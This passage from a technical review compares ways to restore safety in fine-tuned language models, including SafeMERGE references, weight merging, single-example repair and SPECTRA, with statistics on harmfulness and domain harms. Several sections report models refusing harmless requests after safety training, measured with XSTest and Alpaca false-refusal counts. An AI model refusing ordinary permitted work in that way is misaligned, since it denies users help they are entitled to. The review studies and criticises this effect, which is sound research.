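Later work has run broader tests but filled neither gap. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports rates of harmful output below 1% on 12 datasets held out from its development, with accuracy within a point of the task models, but it works while the model is running and doesn't merge weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) extracts a small patch once for each model family and compares it with other repairs. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) counts more than thirty methods for protecting or restoring safety and notes that researchers typically test each one on their own damaged models, with their own judge and baselines.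 Its software library puts many of these methods, including SafeMERGE, into one framework, which should make controlled comparisons easier. The zero-reference run would need no safety training, since a developer could apply SafeMERGE as usual with an adapter full of zeros.

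## Experiments on how much safety data the reference needs

A safety reference model needs little data. Djuhera and colleagues tried four dataset sizes, from 100 to 2,500 examples, and 500 examples were enough for most of the improvement. Above 500, the differences between sizes are mostly too small to trust, and the content of the examples probably matters more than their number.

### Harmfulness at each size

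The table gives harmfulness scores for Djuhera and colleagues' references before merging. The column for zero examples is the original chat model.

| Chat model | Test prompts | 0 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | DirectHarm | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| | HEx-PHI | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DirectHarm | 11.3% | 8.9% | 7.1% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
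| | HEx-PHI | 7.9% | 6.1% | 5.7% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | DirectHarm | 18.2% | 15.5% | 6.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| | HEx-PHI | 11.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | DirectHarm | 14.2% | 11.1% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| | HEx-PHI | 13.2% | 10.9% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The two Llama models improve gradually up to 1,000 examples and then level off. The two Qwen models improve a little with 100 examples and a lot with 500, but get worse at 2,500.

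The experiment varies the number of weight updates along with the amount of data, because every reference trained for ten epochs in batches of 32. Training on the smallest set took about 40 updates, and training on the largest took about 790. The 100-example references may have done poorly because they had too little training, and the 2,500-example Qwen references because they had too much. Training every reference for the same number of updates would show how much the amount of data matters on its own.

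### Which differences are larger than chance

DirectHarm has 400 prompts, so 1.3% is about five unsafe answers and 1.5% is six. The gap between Llama-2's references with 1,000 and 2,500 examples is therefore a single answer. For two scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For these two Llama-2 scores, it is 0.8 percentage points, four times the difference between them. The next table shows each fall in the DirectHarm score divided by its standard error. Chance alone rarely produces a value above 2, and a negative value means harmfulness rose.

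| Chat model | 0 to 100 examples | 100 to 500 | 0 to 500 | 500 to 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 | −1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | −1.6 |

The improvement from 0 to 500 examples is larger than chance would explain for all four models, though only barely for Llama-3.1. The improvement from 100 to 500 is clear only for the Qwen models. No single model improves reliably with the first 100 examples, but the average over all four falls from 12.2% to 9.6%, or 2.3 standard errors, so 100 examples probably help a little.

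The rise in unsafe answers at 2,500 examples is too small to be convincing in either Qwen model on DirectHarm alone. When both models and both lists of prompts are combined, however, unsafe answers rise from about 71 out of 1,460 with 500 examples to about 112 with 2,500, a difference of 3.1 standard errors. These particular 2,500-example references are therefore very likely less safe than the 500-example ones. But each size was trained only once per model, so another run with 2,500 examples might not show the same problem.

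A discrepancy between two papers suggests that the uncertainty is larger than this formula implies. *SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), a study of telecoms models by mostly the same researchers as the SafeMERGE paper, also describes references trained on 1,000 examples from the same collection. Its scores for Llama-2 and Qwen-2 match SafeMERGE's exactly. But for Llama-3.1 it reports 3.8% on DirectHarm and 2.3% on HEx-PHI, while SafeMERGE reports 6.3% and 5.1%. Combined over both lists, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors.

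The two papers may have used different training runs, or one of the tables may contain a mistake. The papers report the same safety scores for the Llama-3.1 telecoms models repaired with this reference, so a mistake or a second round of scoring is more likely than a second reference. Whatever the cause, the 2.5-point gap on DirectHarm is larger than any difference among the 500-, 1,000- and 2,500-example references for Llama-3.1.

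Noise in the scores also affects how a developer should choose a reference. Djuhera and colleagues kept the reference with the lowest harmfulness score, but the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be below the true rate. If three references all had a true rate of 7%, the lowest of their scores would average about 5.9%. Choosing the lowest score is also ambiguous for Qwen-2, because the 500-example reference is safest on DirectHarm and the 1,000-example reference is safest on HEx-PHI.

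Separating two references as close as 7.1% and 6.3% by two standard errors would take nearly 8,000 prompts for each model, about twenty times as many as DirectHarm has. A developer would do better to accept any safety dataset size between 500 and 1,000 and put the effort into testing the merged models.

### Mixing safety data into the task training

Larger sets of safety examples seem to help when developers mix them into the task data instead of training a reference. Djuhera and colleagues tested this method with the same four sizes for GSM8K and PubMedQA. The table averages the reference results over four chat models and the mixed training results over the eight task models.

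| Safety examples | Reference, DirectHarm | Reference, HEx-PHI | Mixed, DirectHarm | Mixed, HEx-PHI | Mixed, task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 8.7% | 23.2% | 14.3% | 70.3% |
| 100 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 17.7% | 12.1% | 69.3% |
| 500 | 5.4% | 3.7% | 15.1% | 10.3% | 69.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 3.1% | 13.2% | 8.8% | 70.0% |
| 2,500 | 6.5% | 4.9% | 12.0% | 8.2% | 70.3% |

With mixed training, harmfulness on DirectHarm was lower at 2,500 safety examples than at 1,000 in all eight cases. Most of these drops are small enough individually to be chance, but if the extra data had no effect, harmfulness would fall in all eight cases only about once in 256 tries. Harmfulness had not clearly levelled off by 2,500 examples, so a larger set might reduce it further. Task accuracy at 2,500 was the same as with no safety data.

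The curves probably differ because, in a mixed dataset, each task batch can undo some of the effect of earlier safety examples, so adding more safety examples corrects this more often. A reference is trained only on safety data, so there is no such effect to correct. Its curve can therefore flatten much earlier, and further training may only make the reference fit the training examples more closely.

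The number of safety examples that mixing needs also depends on the size of the task dataset, though not in a simple way. *SafeCOMM* mixed very different amounts of safety data into three telecoms datasets and measured general harmfulness on DirectHarm. The scores below are averages over Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.

| Task dataset | Task examples in training | Safety examples | Safety share of the mix | Without safety data | With safety data |
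|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSpecLLM | about 64 | 10 | 14% | 19.0% | 10.7% |
| TeleQnA | about 6,400 | 1,000 | 14% | 18.9% | 10.0% |
| TeleData | about 480,000 | 2,500 | 0.5% | 32.7% | 11.4% |

Adding ten safety examples to the smallest dataset nearly halved harmfulness. Adding 2,500 to the largest cut harmfulness by about two-thirds, though they made up only one in every 200 training examples. Neither the number of safety examples nor their share of the mix predicts the result by itself. *SafeCOMM* does not vary the amount of safety data within each dataset, so it can't show the minimum each one needs.

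A developer who uses a reference doesn't face this question again for every task, although its strength in the merge may still need adjusting.

### Where the safety examples come from

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built the collection behind SafeMERGE's references for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They started with a public Anthropic dataset of questions people wrote to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. They picked 2,000 at random and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe replies, mostly refusals, which they checked by hand. GPT-3.5 Turbo also turned the questions into instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide.

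Their paper describes 2,000 such examples, while Djuhera and colleagues' largest set has 2,500. The source of the other 500 is unclear. If they differ in style or quality from the rest, they might help explain why the Qwen references got worse.

Bianchi and colleagues tested how much safety data a developer should add when first teaching a base model to follow instructions. They added between 100 and 2,000 of their safety examples to 20,000 harmless ones from Alpaca, and trained two sizes of the original LLaMA and a Falcon model on the mixture. Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially.

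That range matches the one for SafeMERGE's references, but partly by coincidence. Bianchi and colleagues taught refusal to models that had never had safety training, while Djuhera and colleagues strengthened chat models that already refused most harmful requests. With other models, these two tasks may need different amounts of data.

In Bianchi and colleagues' tests, adding 2,000 safety examples barely changed LLaMA 7B's general ability. Its score went from 77.2% to 77.1% on BoolQ and from 79.7% to 79.3% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. The researchers found harm only when they tested for over-refusal.

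### Over-refusal

Bianchi and colleagues gave the models 50 harmless questions from XSTest, a set of prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of the questions as if they were harmful. The problem grew with the number of safety examples, and ordinary benchmarks did not reveal it.

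The researchers suggest that the training data had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If the word "kill" appears only in prompts that are refused, a model can learn to refuse whenever the word appears. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to add contrasting examples, such as questions about killing weeds with helpful answers. Using less safety data would also reduce the problem, but it would make the model somewhat less safe.

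This matters for SafeMERGE because Djuhera and colleagues choose the reference by harmfulness alone, which does not penalise over-refusal. They also train it only on safety examples, going through them ten times, whereas harmless instructions made up at least 91% of Bianchi and colleagues' training mixture.

There are two reasons to expect less over-refusal in the merged models. The selection rule favours sets of 500 or 1,000 examples, which are smaller than the set that caused the worst over-refusal in LLaMA, and only 10% to 40% of each merged update comes from the reference. But this expectation is an inference, not a measurement, and Alssum and colleagues' DER models over-refused even though their initial safety training had included harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

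A developer could check for false refusals with little compute by running XSTest on the chat model, the reference and the merged model. A reference with slightly higher harmfulness but far fewer false refusals would often be the better choice. Fifty prompts are enough to detect a problem as large as the one Bianchi and colleagues found, but too few to detect a much smaller one, since a false-refusal rate of 10% would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

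### Repair with no safety data

The original chat model can serve as a reference without any new safety data. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, average the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{chat}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{task}}.$$

They tried nine values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best task performance on held-out data, so even this choice used no harmful prompts. They tested three chat models on four tasks (reasoning, answering patients' questions, writing code and calling software tools) and trained each combination three times with different random seeds. The table gives the share of answers on HEx-PHI that WildGuard, an open safety classifier, labeled harmful.

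| Chat model | Before fine-tuning | Version | Reasoning | Medical | Code | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.2% | Fine-tuned | 12.4% | 38.9% | 11.7% | 3.5% |
| | | Merged | 6.4% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0% | Fine-tuned | 0.5% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| | | Merged | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1% | Fine-tuned | 17.9% | 12.4% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| | | Merged | 12.3% | 11.1% | 7.9% | 9.4% |

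For Llama-3, the merge removed most of the damage on average and nearly all of it for the medical task. It also improved task performance in nine of the twelve combinations. For Qwen2.5, the merged models averaged 10.2% harmful answers, compared with 11.6% after fine-tuning and 9.1% originally. Pulling the weights back toward the chat model could not help much because Qwen2.5 started near 9%.

Djuhera and colleagues' main objection is that the method assumes the chat model is safe enough to serve as the reference. They say Mistral-7B-Instruct isn't, and note that Llama-3.1's chat model is noticeably less safe than Llama-2's.

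Their other objection, that merging with the chat model erases much of what fine-tuning taught, is weaker. This merge lost 3.3 points of task accuracy on average in their tests, but they did not follow Farn and colleagues' procedure exactly. The formula they give adds half of the chat model's weights to all of the task model's weights instead of averaging the two. They presumably rescaled the result, since a model with weights 1.5 times too large would probably not work. But they used one fixed merging strength, while Farn and colleagues choose $\lambda$ separately for each task. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same freedom to tune their strength.

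When a chat model is already very safe, it makes sense to try the merge without safety data first, since this takes almost no extra work. Training a reference is more worthwhile when the chat model itself gives more unsafe answers than the developer can accept.

### Repair with one example

Zhang and colleagues show that a single safety example can be enough to repair a damaged model, provided each model is retrained. To find that example, they wrote 256 harmful requests in 11 categories and had Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse them. They then searched for the example that, after training on it, brought the repaired model's responses closest to the original chat model's on harmful prompts and to the fine-tuned model's on task prompts.

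They trained the damaged models on the chosen example for ten epochs. The table shows attack success rates on two models for which the result was less than perfect. (Llama-3.1's rates all fell to zero.)

| Fine-tuning data | Mistral-7B, before repair | Mistral-7B, after repair | Qwen2.5-7B, before repair | Qwen2.5-7B, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 34.5% | 17.0% | 27.0% | 9.7% |
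| GSM8K | 29.4% | 16.4% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| SAMSum | 45.2% | 18.5% | 33.9% | 10.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 98.5% | 16.4% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 100.0% | 17.0% | 100.0% | 10.6% |

Task scores fell by at most 0.3 points. The repaired models were somewhat safer than the original chat models, which had attack success rates of 23.6% for Mistral and 12.1% for Qwen2.5, but they were still far from fully safe. The amount of damage before repair made almost no difference to the final attack success rates. A Qwen2.5 model that had answered every harmful prompt ended with nearly the same rate as one fine-tuned only on mathematics.

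The method also worked on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Training on database queries had raised the model's attack success rate from zero to 12.4%, and the repair brought it back to zero. That test used ten safety examples because the service does not accept fewer.

When Zhang and colleagues repaired models with larger safety sets, safety hardly improved and task performance dropped noticeably. The opposite happened when Djuhera and colleagues mixed safety data into the task training. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues used the safety data after task training was over, so nothing offset the extra safety training.

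### Why one example can be enough

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that all refusals push the weights in nearly the same few directions. They compute the gradient for one safety example and break it into separate directions, each with a strength $\sigma_i$, from strongest to weakest. The share of the gradient's energy in the top $k$ directions is

$$\text{CER}(k)=\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

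With $k=20$, this share is 86% for Llama-2 and between 92% and 95% for the other three models they measured. They then compare the directions from one example with those from all 256 together. The overlap is between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 would mean the directions from the single example lie entirely within those from the full set.

Both numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so a short example's gradient has few directions whatever its content. The overlap score depends on how many directions the full set has. If those directions filled three-quarters of the available space, even a random example would score about 0.75. Zhang and colleagues do not report the score for random directions or unrelated examples, so the overlap is hard to interpret.

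A more convincing experiment adds only the strongest directions of the safety gradient to a damaged model, without ordinary training:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{task}}-\alpha\,\eta\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the two vectors that define each direction. Twenty directions were enough to restore the original level of safety. This shows directly that a small correction can repair the model, which the gradient measurements alone cannot.

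But the right strength falls in a narrow range. On a Llama-2 model whose safety was damaged by fine-tuning on database queries and harmful examples, the attack success rate stayed fairly high until $\alpha$ passed about 0.8. Above 1.2, the model began refusing harmless requests and its task performance collapsed. A fixed strength would have to fall in this range for every task model. SafeMERGE may be less sensitive to strength because it uses only a small share of a full reference, but the result is another reason to test merged models for over-refusal.

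Zhang and colleagues also prove that the number of training steps the repair needs does not grow with the size of the model. If the safety loss curves sharply in only about $r$ directions, and the gradient is large whenever the loss is well above its minimum, each step shrinks the gap between the loss and its minimum by a constant factor, and the number of steps grows with $r$ instead of the number of weights. Consistent with this, repairs of Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all converged within ten epochs. The theorem covers only the loss on the example used for training, so it explains why a model quickly learns to refuse one request but not why it then refuses hundreds of others.

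### Why one example would not make a good reference

Zhang and colleagues' finding that one example is enough probably doesn't apply to a reusable reference, because the two methods start from different models. They train a damaged model, which needs a lot of correction, whereas a SafeMERGE reference starts from the undamaged chat model, which already refuses the request in the example.

Refusal examples give a damaged model a larger training signal than they give a chat model. If a model gives the next word of a refusal probability $p$, the push on that word's score is proportional to $1-p$. If a damaged model gives the word a probability of 5% and the chat model gives it 95%, the push is 0.95 for the damaged model and 0.05 for the chat model, which is 19 times smaller. A chat model might phrase its refusal differently, which would increase the push, but it would then mostly be learning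 new wording.

Retraining also adapts to the amount of damage. A badly damaged model has a high loss on the example, so it receives large updates, which shrink as it learns to refuse. However, each task model needs its own training run, which requires access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service. The run is short, taking about a minute of GPU time for Llama-2.

SafeGene combines parts of both approaches, since Wang and colleagues train its adapter on a damaged copy of the chat model and then reuse it. One could try the same with a single safety example by repairing one damaged model, saving the change in its weights, and adding that change to other task models. Comparing the results with those from retraining each model separately would test the case for reuse and take little compute.

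The single example brought Qwen2.5 to between 9% and 11%, slightly below its original 12.1%. Djuhera and colleagues' 500-example reference for the same model scored 3.0% on HEx-PHI, down from 13.2%. The judges differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that one example mostly restores existing safety, while a few hundred can add to it. Much of that added safety is lost in merging, though. SafeMERGE's repaired Qwen-2.5 models scored 10.3% and 8.7%, about the same as the models repaired with one example.

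### Reasoning models

Nearly all these experiments use models that answer immediately. Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning first, and a bare refusal gives them no example of how to reason about a harmful request. *STAR-1* (2025) provides 1,000 safety examples whose answers include such reasoning. Fine-tuning on them improved reasoning models' safety by about 40% on average and reduced their reasoning performance by about 1%. A set of roughly 1,000 examples can therefore work for these models too. But *STAR-1* trained the models directly, and merging a reference into a reasoning model could disturb its chain of reasoning in ways the final answer does not show.

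### Content and coverage

Experiments with a fixed number of safety examples show how much the examples' content matters. Zhang and colleagues started with a Llama-2 model damaged by 100 harmful examples, which had an attack success rate of 95.2%. They repaired it using a single refusal, trying one from each category in turn.

| Subject of the single refusal | Attack success rate after repair |
|---|---|
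| Bypassing security checks (general) | 0.0% |
| Doing something harmful or illegal (general) | 0.0% |
| Counterfeiting money | 0.6% |
| Revealing private data | 1.2% |
| Manipulating the stock market | 12.4% |
| Personal investment advice | 15.2% |
| Writing ransomware | 16.4% |

An example of refusing to give investment advice removed most of the harm, even though it has little to do with bombs or fraud. But the choice of example changed the result by 16 points, more than any change in reference size did in Djuhera and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used one set of examples at each size, so a better choice of 100 examples might have matched their 500. DualSelect's experiments also suggest that the choice of examples matters, since a selected tenth of its safety pool outperformed the whole pool.

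The form of the requests in the safety data also matters. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on the original questions instead of the instructions rewritten from them, and these models complied more often with harmful instructions. An even mixture of the two forms worked about as well as instructions alone. They also found that a model trained without safety data usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but would write an argument for the claim when instructed to. Adding many examples in one form may therefore improve safety less than adding a few in another.

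The quality of the answers seems to matter less, at least for repair. In one example that Zhang and colleagues took from an Anthropic dataset, the assistant responds to a vague request for "something bad" by saying that it doesn't understand. This example still reduced the attack success rate to zero on both Llama models, although Mistral ended at 19.6%, compared with 14.1% for the best example. Bianchi and colleagues avoided such data for their own training because a model can learn to feign confusion instead of refusing. Users would notice this problem even though a harmfulness score would not detect it.

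Coverage, meaning the range of harms in the safety data, is harder to judge from these results. In Farn and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning Llama-3 for reasoning or medical questions increased harmful answers in all 11 categories of HEx-PHI, with the largest increases in malware, fraud and political campaigning. Merging reduced harm in most categories, but some did not improve. An average score can hide this, so a developer should check each category separately. But each category has only 30 prompts, so one extra unsafe answer changes its score by more than three points.

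For a harm that the chat model never learned to recognise, even a much larger set of general refusals would probably not help.

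## Tests of general safety models on harms specific to one field

A safety reference trained on general refusals also works against harms specific to telecoms, at least when the requests are openly harmful. In the fullest test so far, merging brought the rate of harmful answers to telecoms requests back to about that of the original chat models. Nobody seems to have trained a telecoms safety reference to see whether it would do better. In the closest comparison, from medicine, medical safety data worked better than general data, though it did so on general harms as well as medical ones.

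### Harmful telecoms requests

In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on TeleData, TeleQnA and TSpecLLM, which contain questions drawn from telecoms standards and engineering practice. Telecoms experts compiled 125 harmful prompts, called TeleHarm, to test for harms specific to the field. The prompts fall into five categories: radio equipment, access and authentication, the core network and its signalling, operators' infrastructure and support systems, and privacy and social engineering. The researchers used Llama-Guard-3-8B to judge the chat models' answers.

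The reference for each chat model came from 1,000 of the general safety examples by Bianchi and colleagues. The table shows harmfulness scores on TeleHarm, and its last two columns show task accuracy.

| Chat model | Task data | Chat model | Task model | Safety data mixed in | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE | Accuracy, task model | Accuracy, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TeleData | 2.3% | 28.0% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 38.7% | 38.5% |
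| | TeleQnA | 2.3% | 10.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| | TSpecLLM | 2.3% | 14.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 44.2% | 43.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TeleData | 5.5% | 22.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 47.6% | 47.3% |
| | TeleQnA | 5.5% | 16.0% | 7.3% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 67.8% | 67.1% |
| | TSpecLLM | 5.5% | 16.0% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 62.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B | TeleData | 7.0% | 26.0% | 8.2% | 9.5% | 6.5% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
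| | TeleQnA | 7.0% | 14.5% | 8.7% | 9.4% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | TSpecLLM | 7.0% | 18.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 6.5% | 28.3% | 28.3% |

SafeMERGE had the lowest harmfulness of the three repairs in all nine cases and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points. The drops in harmfulness range from about two to nearly six standard errors, so the overall effect is clear. Most of the gaps between repairs are too small to trust individually.

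With 125 prompts, each answer counts for 0.8 percentage points, so every score from a single run should be a multiple of 0.8. Six of the nine task models have scores that are not, including 22.0% and 26.0%. These could be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs.

Averaging over the nine models shows how the repair of telecoms harms compares with the repair of general ones.

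| Harmful prompts | Chat model | Task model | Safety data mixed in | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleHarm | 4.9% | 18.3% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| DirectHarm | 11.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 7.1% | 14.4% | 7.2% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

The merged models were safer than the original chat models on the two general lists, but on TeleHarm merging only restored the chat models' level of safety. General refusals may restore a model's existing caution about telecoms without adding to it, but the evidence is thin. If TeleHarm scores had fallen below the chat models' by the same proportion as DirectHarm scores, the average would have been 3.9% instead of 5.0%, a difference of little more than one prompt per model.

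The SafeMERGE paper (Djuhera et al.) reports results on the same three datasets for four chat models, using only general harmful prompts. The harmfulness scores for the three models in both papers are identical, so SafeMERGE does not independently confirm the first paper's results. It adds Qwen-2.5, whose DirectHarm scores after fine-tuning ranged from 21.2% to 29.7%. Merging reduced them to 10.1–11.5%, below the chat model's 14.2%, and accuracy rose slightly. RESTA again lost about four-fifths of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added.

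The two papers give different accounts of how much tuning these results needed. The SafeMERGE paper describes reusing earlier thresholds with a single $\alpha$, while *SafeCOMM* describes searching thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 and several values of $\alpha$ for the best trade-off. The two procedures would be unlikely to produce identical scores. This discrepancy weakens the telecoms results as evidence that a developer can reuse the settings unchanged in a new field.

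### How much telecoms knowledge TeleHarm requires

Djuhera and colleagues illustrate the danger with a request for ways to destroy a public base station. A model can recognise this as harmful without knowing how a base station works. If most of TeleHarm is like this, the test is useful for showing that general refusals extend to new vocabulary, but it does not show that they cover harms only an engineer would notice. Before any telecoms training, the chat models gave fewer unsafe answers on TeleHarm than on either general list, which is consistent with this reading.

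Those low scores could also mean the judge missed some of the harm. Llama-Guard sorts unsafe answers into 14 general categories, and most of the answers it flagged from one telecoms model fell under non-violent crime, followed by privacy violations and defamation. It may not flag a plausible configuration command that would expose subscribers' data. Telecoms engineers could check this by grading a sample of the answers Llama-Guard marked safe.

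There is some evidence on why general refusals help with openly harmful requests. Djuhera and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models with those of the unaligned base model on TeleHarm prompts. The predictions differed strongly for the first few tokens and then became nearly the same. Refusing a telecoms request therefore seems to depend on the opening words of the reply, as refusing a general one does. General safety data trains models to produce those words.

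Djuhera and colleagues also tried adding some refusals of telecoms requests and saw "no notable gains". They conclude that the general data generalise well to telecoms. They give no scores and don't say how many examples they added. The remark also seems to concern mixing safety data into the task training, not building a reference. A gain would also be hard to detect with TeleHarm's 125 prompts. If a telecoms reference halved harmful answers from 5% to 2.5%, the difference would be about one standard error, and reaching two would take around 460 prompts.

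### Telecoms models without safety training

*SafeCOMM* also covers two published models that started out much less safe. Their makers took a base model and trained it further on a large body of telecoms text, a step called continued pre-training. They then taught it to follow instructions, using a dataset with no safety examples. Any repair therefore has to add safety that the models never had. The table compares them with the official chat models of the same size.

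| Model | Harmful prompts | Official chat model | Telecoms model | Safety data mixed in | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TeleHarm | 6.5% | 43.8% | 13.9% | 17.5% | 9.4% |
| | DirectHarm | 12.2% | 78.2% | 15.5% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| | HEx-PHI | 6.9% | 73.0% | 11.7% | 19.4% | 11.1% |
| Gemma-2B | TeleHarm | 5.5% | 50.0% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| | DirectHarm | 6.8% | 77.7% | 13.5% | 21.5% | 11.9% |
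| | HEx-PHI | 3.0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 18.2% | 9.3% |

SafeMERGE removed most of the harm, and accuracy on the three telecoms tests fell by at most 0.6 points. Unlike most of the fine-tuned models, these two remained less safe than the official chat models on every list.

It is surprising that blending in 30% of a small adapter could do this much for a model that had never learned to refuse. Safe LoRA, which uses no reference, achieved about three-quarters of the improvement on TeleHarm for Llama and more for Gemma. The way Djuhera and colleagues prepared the models may explain these results. They extracted LoRA adapters from the finished weights but don't say which model they subtracted. If it was the official chat model, the repair started from weights that already refused harmful requests, and the low-rank adapter may have left out much of what made the telecoms model harmful. The results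 are therefore poor evidence of how much safety a general reference can add by itself.

### General and medical safety data compared

In *MedSafetyBench*, Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) made the direct comparison that is missing for telecoms. They defined medical harm using the American Medical Association's nine principles of ethics, which cover matters such as honesty, confidentiality and responsibility to patients. They used GPT-4 and a jailbroken Llama-2 to write 1,800 requests that break these principles, such as how to alter a record to hide a diagnostic error. GPT-4 then wrote a refusal with a short explanation for each request. Twenty-five doctors judged that 91% of the requests they reviewed broke at least one principle.

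Half of the examples were for training and half for testing. Han and colleagues fine-tuned three medical models that had no prior safety training on 900 general examples, 900 medical examples or all 1,800. The general examples came from Bianchi and colleagues' collection, the same source as SafeMERGE's references. GPT-3.5 rated how far each answer complied with the request, from 1 (refused) to 5 (complied fully).

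The table shows how much the average rating fell, averaged over the three models. The second column gives the original gap between the medical models and the Llama-2 chat models of the same size, which is roughly the largest fall that training could be expected to produce.

| Harmful prompts | Gap to chat model | General data | Medical data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (HEx-PHI) | 2.27 | 1.40 | 1.87 | 2.24 |
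| Medical, written by GPT-4 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| Medical, written by Llama-2 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

General data closed 62% to 66% of the gap on all three lists, so general refusals were about as effective against medical harm as against the general harm they were meant for. This is the best evidence that general safety data transfer to another field.

Medical data did better, closing 83% to 91% of the gap. But it also beat general data on the general prompts for all three models, so better coverage of medical harm can't be the whole explanation. The style of the answers may matter more. GPT-4 wrote the refusals in the medical set, which are firm and uniform, while GPT-3.5 wrote the general set. In one published example, a model trained on the general set answered a request to spread misinformation with mild advice to be honest, whereas a model trained on the medical set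 would typically open with an apology and a refusal.

The advantage of medical data was largest on GPT-4's prompts, at 28 percentage points of the gap, compared with 21 or 22 on the other two lists. Those prompts contain more medical jargon, so covering the field may also help slightly. The combined set closed almost the entire gap, but it was also twice as large. A set of 450 general and 450 medical examples would have been a fairer comparison.

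Scores on four medical exams and question sets stayed about the same after the safety training. Han and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. These models were learning to refuse for the first time, so the advantage of medical data could be smaller for a SafeMERGE reference, which starts from a chat model.

### Medicine, law and finance

A general repair can reduce field-specific harm without any safety data from the field. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repaired five published models for medicine, law and finance. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction $r$ from the original chat model, using general prompts as Arditi and colleagues did. It then edits selected weight matrices in the specialised model:

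$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W.$$

The projection $\Pi$ keeps only the main directions of the layer's output on harmful prompts. The edit adds $\alpha\,(r^\top \Pi h)\,r$ to an ordinary output $h$, and this term should be large when the prompt is harmful and small otherwise. Unlike a SafeMERGE reference, SPECTRA needs no training, but Chhabra and colleagues tuned its strength for each model.

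They measured general safety on 100 AdvBench prompts. For medicine, they used MedSafetyBench's test requests. For the other two fields, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write candidate prompts, then selected 201 for law and 142 for finance by hand. The table shows ASR before and after the repair. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in false refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

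| Model | Field | General ASR, before | General ASR, after | Field ASR, before | Field ASR, after | False refusals, SPECTRA | False refusals, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Medicine | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 | +14.4 |
| | Law | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 | +19.1 |
| | Finance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 7.1% | +0.1 | +13.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Medicine | 1.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 | +11.2 |
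| | Finance | 21.0% | 0.0% | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 | +16.4 |

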